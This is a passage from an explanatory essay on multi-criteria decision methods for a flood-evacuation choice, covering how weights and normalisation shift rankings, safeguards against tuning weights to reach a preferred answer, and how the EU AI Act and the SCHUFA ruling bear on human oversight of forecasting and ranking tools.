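| Stay in place | 0.780 | 0.106 | 0.693 | 0.035 | 0.049 |

The imaginary best option has the lowest figure in each column (0.087 and 0.092), and the worst has the highest (0.780 and 0.142). Each option's score is its distance from the worst divided by the sum of its distances from the best and the worst.

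An official who saw only the two rankings would have no sound basis for choosing between them, and might pick the method she had heard of or the answer she already preferred.

The two methods disagree because they put different values on a death. Compared with evacuating, staging leads to 0.8 more expected deaths and saves 10,500 person-days. Evacuating is therefore better if a death counts for more than $10{,}500 / 0.8 = 13{,}125$ person-days. On the town's fixed scales, a weight of 0.8 makes a death count for 10,000 person-days, which is below that threshold. In TOPSIS, a death adds $0.8/9.23$ to the weighted figure and a thousand person-days add $0.2/42.27$, so a death counts for about 18,300 person-days, which is above it.

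The methods therefore represented different preferences, even though they used the same weights. The officials chose the weight of 0.8 for the town's fixed scales, and it has no meaning on other scales. If TOPSIS uses the town's fixed scales instead of vector normalisation, with everything else unchanged, it also scores staging higher, by 0.901 to 0.884.

Vector normalisation also makes the trade-off between deaths and person-days depend on which options are included. Staying in place is worse than staging on both criteria, so an analyst could reasonably delete it before starting. TOPSIS would still put evacuation first, but a death would count for about 69,500 person-days instead of 18,300. Either figure would be hard to defend to the council because nobody chose it.

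This is a good but incomplete reply to the objection. Outranking methods such as ELECTRE have no single exchange rate, and TOPSIS reduces to one so neatly here only because each of the two leading options is best on one criterion. The record should therefore also state the trade itself, which is 0.8 more expected deaths in return for 10,500 fewer person-days. Anyone can then accept or reject the trade without knowing which method produced the ranking.

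The officials' figure isn't precise either. They gave disruption 25 points against 100 for deaths, and lowering the 25 to 19 would have been enough to put evacuation first. Few people could say with confidence that they meant 25 and not 19. At $p = 0.45$, the options are nearly tied and the town loses little if it picks the wrong one, but a ranking that gives only their order doesn't show this.

### Choosing the weights to get the answer

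If such small changes can reverse the ranking, someone who wants a particular answer can get it and then present it as the result of a neutral analysis. This is worse than an open decision without any method, because the numbers make it harder to challenge. Any one of these changes would be enough to put evacuation first at $p = 0.45$:

| What someone changes | Original | Enough to reverse the ranking |
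|---|---|---|
| Points for disruption, with 100 for deaths | 25 | 19 |
| Worst case on the death scale, with the same weights | 20 deaths | 15 deaths |
| Deaths if the flood comes while the buses are waiting | 4 | 4.6 |
| Flood probability | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Method | Weighted sum | TOPSIS with vector normalisation |

Publishing the weights isn't enough, because only the first change affects them. Shortening the death scale raises the value of a death from 10,000 to 13,333 person-days, even though it looks like a technicality.

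The best safeguard is to fix the weights, scales and method before anyone sees the forecast, and to keep a dated copy with someone outside the mayor's office. An official could still work out in March which weights would favour evacuation, because the town always has the same three options, but those weights would then apply to every later flood. Raising the weight on deaths from 0.8 to just over 0.84 would lower the threshold for evacuating from 0.486 to 0.45 every time, and the official would have to defend all the extra evacuations.

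Changing the weights after seeing the result can be legitimate. An official who thinks the result can't be right may have noticed a missing criterion, or learned for the first time what her weights imply, and forbidding changes would stop her from acting on it. It seems better to allow changes but keep both results in the record, with the time, the reason and the name of whoever made the change. A reviewer should then recalculate the exchange rate between criteria, since a weight can change merely because a criterion's scale did.

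It also helps if the people who set the weights and thresholds have no stake in the result. A bus company should not decide how much weight disruption gets, and the supplier of the flood model should not choose the threshold at which the model's alarms lead to action.

### Who answers for what

Even an accurate record can leave it unclear who is responsible. A company built the river model, an engineer estimated the deaths, the council set the weights, an analyst wrote the formula and the mayor made the choice. Each can truthfully say that the outcome depended on someone else, a difficulty ethicists call the problem of many hands.

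It is fair to hold the mayor responsible only for the parts of the decision she could control, although the usual view is that she is responsible because she decided. With ten minutes and no knowledge of hydrology, she can't tell whether a forecast of 45% should have been 60%. If she takes the blame for that error, having a human decide mainly protects the supplier from blame. It would be fairer for the supplier to answer for the calibration of the forecasts, the engineer for the consequence estimates, the council for the exchange rate, and the mayor for the choice and any departure from the ranking. Responsibility can be divided this way because the record keeps these entries separate.

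Some people would rather reduce the mayor's discretion, for instance with an automatic rule for releasing aid. Such a rule can stop politicians from delaying aid for their own reasons, and anyone can check whether it was followed. But it shifts the discretion to whoever chose the data, the threshold and the places covered, usually long before the emergency and with fewer people watching. The record should also show who made those choices and why.

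None of this includes the views of the residents, who bear the consequences and may never have heard of the weights. A frail person who could die in a night evacuation may judge the trade-off differently from a shopkeeper, and even a perfect record of the council's reasoning won't show that. The council should at least explain in plain words the exchange rate its weights imply, publish it, and ask for objections while there is time to change it.

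### The AI Act and emergency services

The European Union's AI Act (2024) offers a test of how far "a person made the final decision" is enough to justify a decision. It classes certain uses of AI as "high-risk", which means they are legal but carry extra duties. These uses include evaluating and classifying emergency calls, dispatching police, firefighters or medical aid, setting priorities for dispatch, and triaging emergency patients.

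A flood forecast is not on this list. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), a forecasting system is covered only if its maker specifically intends it for deciding when or where to send emergency services. The Commission's examples put the boundary roughly here:

| System | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Models how a wildfire may spread, or identifies flood-prone regions | Not covered |
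| Interprets flood or fire risk before a probable emergency, to help set priorities that analysts and the commander then evaluate and confirm | Covered, but exempt as a preparatory task |
| Shows rescuers where casualties are, without evaluating who comes first | Covered, but exempt |
| Predicts a wildfire and clearly recommends where to send staff, who still decide | High-risk |

The last example matters most for MCDA because the system is high-risk even though a person makes the decision. The European Commission also suggests that emergency services may include organisations that carry out evacuations. The legal boundary is therefore close to the one between forecasting and weighing criteria. A tool that only fills in the flood town's performance table would probably avoid the high-risk duties, but one that also recommends evacuating or staging the buses probably would not.

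The exemption doesn't apply to a system that profiles individuals, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate them. Such a system is always high-risk if its use is on the list, so a program that predicts which named residents will need rescue couldn't be exempted as merely preparatory. A ranking of census tracts, like the one for hurricane rescue in the United States, doesn't profile anyone if it uses only group data.

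Splitting the forecast from the ranking could also leave a gap in the Act's coverage. When one of a bank's AI systems passes its output to another that scores customers' credit, the draft treats only the scoring system as high-risk. By the same logic, the river model could fall outside the rules, and the duties would apply only to the ranking tool. But the Act's recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written by people, and a weighted sum may well fit that description. In that case neither tool would be covered, although the town uses both to decide when to send the buses. Regulators could avoid this by treating the two as one system, which the draft leaves to be decided case by case.

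These examples are not final. The European Commission invited comments on its draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* until 23 July 2026, before formal adoption.

The duties themselves don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, set these dates instead:

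| Case | Date |
|---|---|
| Emergency dispatch, call classification, and triage tools that are not medical devices | 2 December 2027 |
| AI covered through product-safety law, which includes some medical devices used for triage | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems for public authorities that were already in use when the rules started | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

An emergency centre that installs a dispatch system in November 2027 could have until August 2030 to comply, unless the system's design changes significantly before then.

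### What human oversight requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* text requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The people who oversee such a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

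To interpret the ranking correctly, the flood town's mayor would need to know that staging came first, that its lead over evacuation is worth only 2,500 person-days, and that a small rise in the forecast would reverse the order. She can find the size of the lead and the possible reversal in the record's sensitivity entry.

Awareness of bias is a weaker protection. In one experiment described earlier, a deadline made people follow faulty advice more often if they saw it before answering. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticizes the Act for focusing on the companies that provide systems and not adequately addressing design and context as causes of the bias. Even if a supplier includes a warning in the manual, the mayor could still face a flashing recommendation with four minutes to decide. Having her write down a provisional choice before she sees the recommendation would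 probably help more.

The power to override is also hard to judge from the outside. If the mayor has never overruled the ranking, she may be deferring to it, or she may have agreed with it each time. Organisers of an exercise could help to find out which by giving her a ranking that ignores a closed road and seeing whether she notices.

### When a score counts as the decision

European judges have considered a case in which one organisation calculated a probability and another made the formal decision. SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked for an explanation, SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA,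 made the decisions.

The legal question was whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions made solely by automated means. In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court went through three conditions:

1. There must be a decision. The court read this word broadly enough to include the calculation of a probability.
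2. It must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's calculation did.
3. It must have legal effects on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. It did, because banks relied strongly on the score and refused a loan in almost every case where it was too low.

The court concluded that when a score plays a "determining role" in granting credit, producing it is already a decision. Producing the score is then forbidden unless an exception applies, such as a law that permits it and includes safeguards.

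The court also gave the practical reason that, if the score were only a preparatory step, a person refused a loan would get no explanation of it from SCHUFA or the bank. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because the bank would be the one deciding, and the bank couldn't explain it because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it.

The same could happen in the flood town. With the weights fixed, the forecast alone determines the ranking. Staging ranks first at a forecast of 0.45, and evacuation ranks first at 0.49. If the mayor follows the ranking in almost every case, the forecast plays a determining role, and the supplier can't fairly say that it only provided information. The supplier doesn't know the town's weights, and the town doesn't know how the model works, so a resident who asks why the buses waited may get an incomplete explanation from each.

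This goes beyond the ruling in several ways. The CJEU was interpreting a law about personal data, and data about a river isn't personal, so no resident could use the judgment to demand an explanation of a flood probability. The case concerned credit, and the court didn't consider emergencies or weights that a council had published. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out that the court also accepted the referring German court's finding that banks relied heavily on the score. In another case, somebody would first have to prove such reliance.

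Patient triage is much closer to the situation in the ruling. Suppose a program predicts each patient's chance of survival from their medical records, and hurried staff follow the resulting ranking almost every time. The prediction uses personal data, concerns one person and can affect them very seriously. The judgment doesn't decide such a case, but a hospital would be unwise to rely on a nurse's confirmation of each result to keep its system outside the ruling. The GDPR also applies now, while the AI Act's duties for these systems are still at least a year away.

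The ruling also makes it less clear how the AI Act's exemption for preparatory tasks would work in practice. The exemption depends on analysts and a commander evaluating the system's output. If they almost always approve it without looking, the situation resembles the one in which the court refused to call a score preparatory. The two laws have different purposes, so a court might not apply the same reasoning to the AI Act. A town that claims the exemption should still keep evidence of what its commander checked.

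The town can deal with the divided explanation more directly by requiring the supplier, in its contract, to state which data went into each forecast, how well past forecasts matched what happened on similar rivers, and what the model can't take into account. The town could then answer the resident's question itself.
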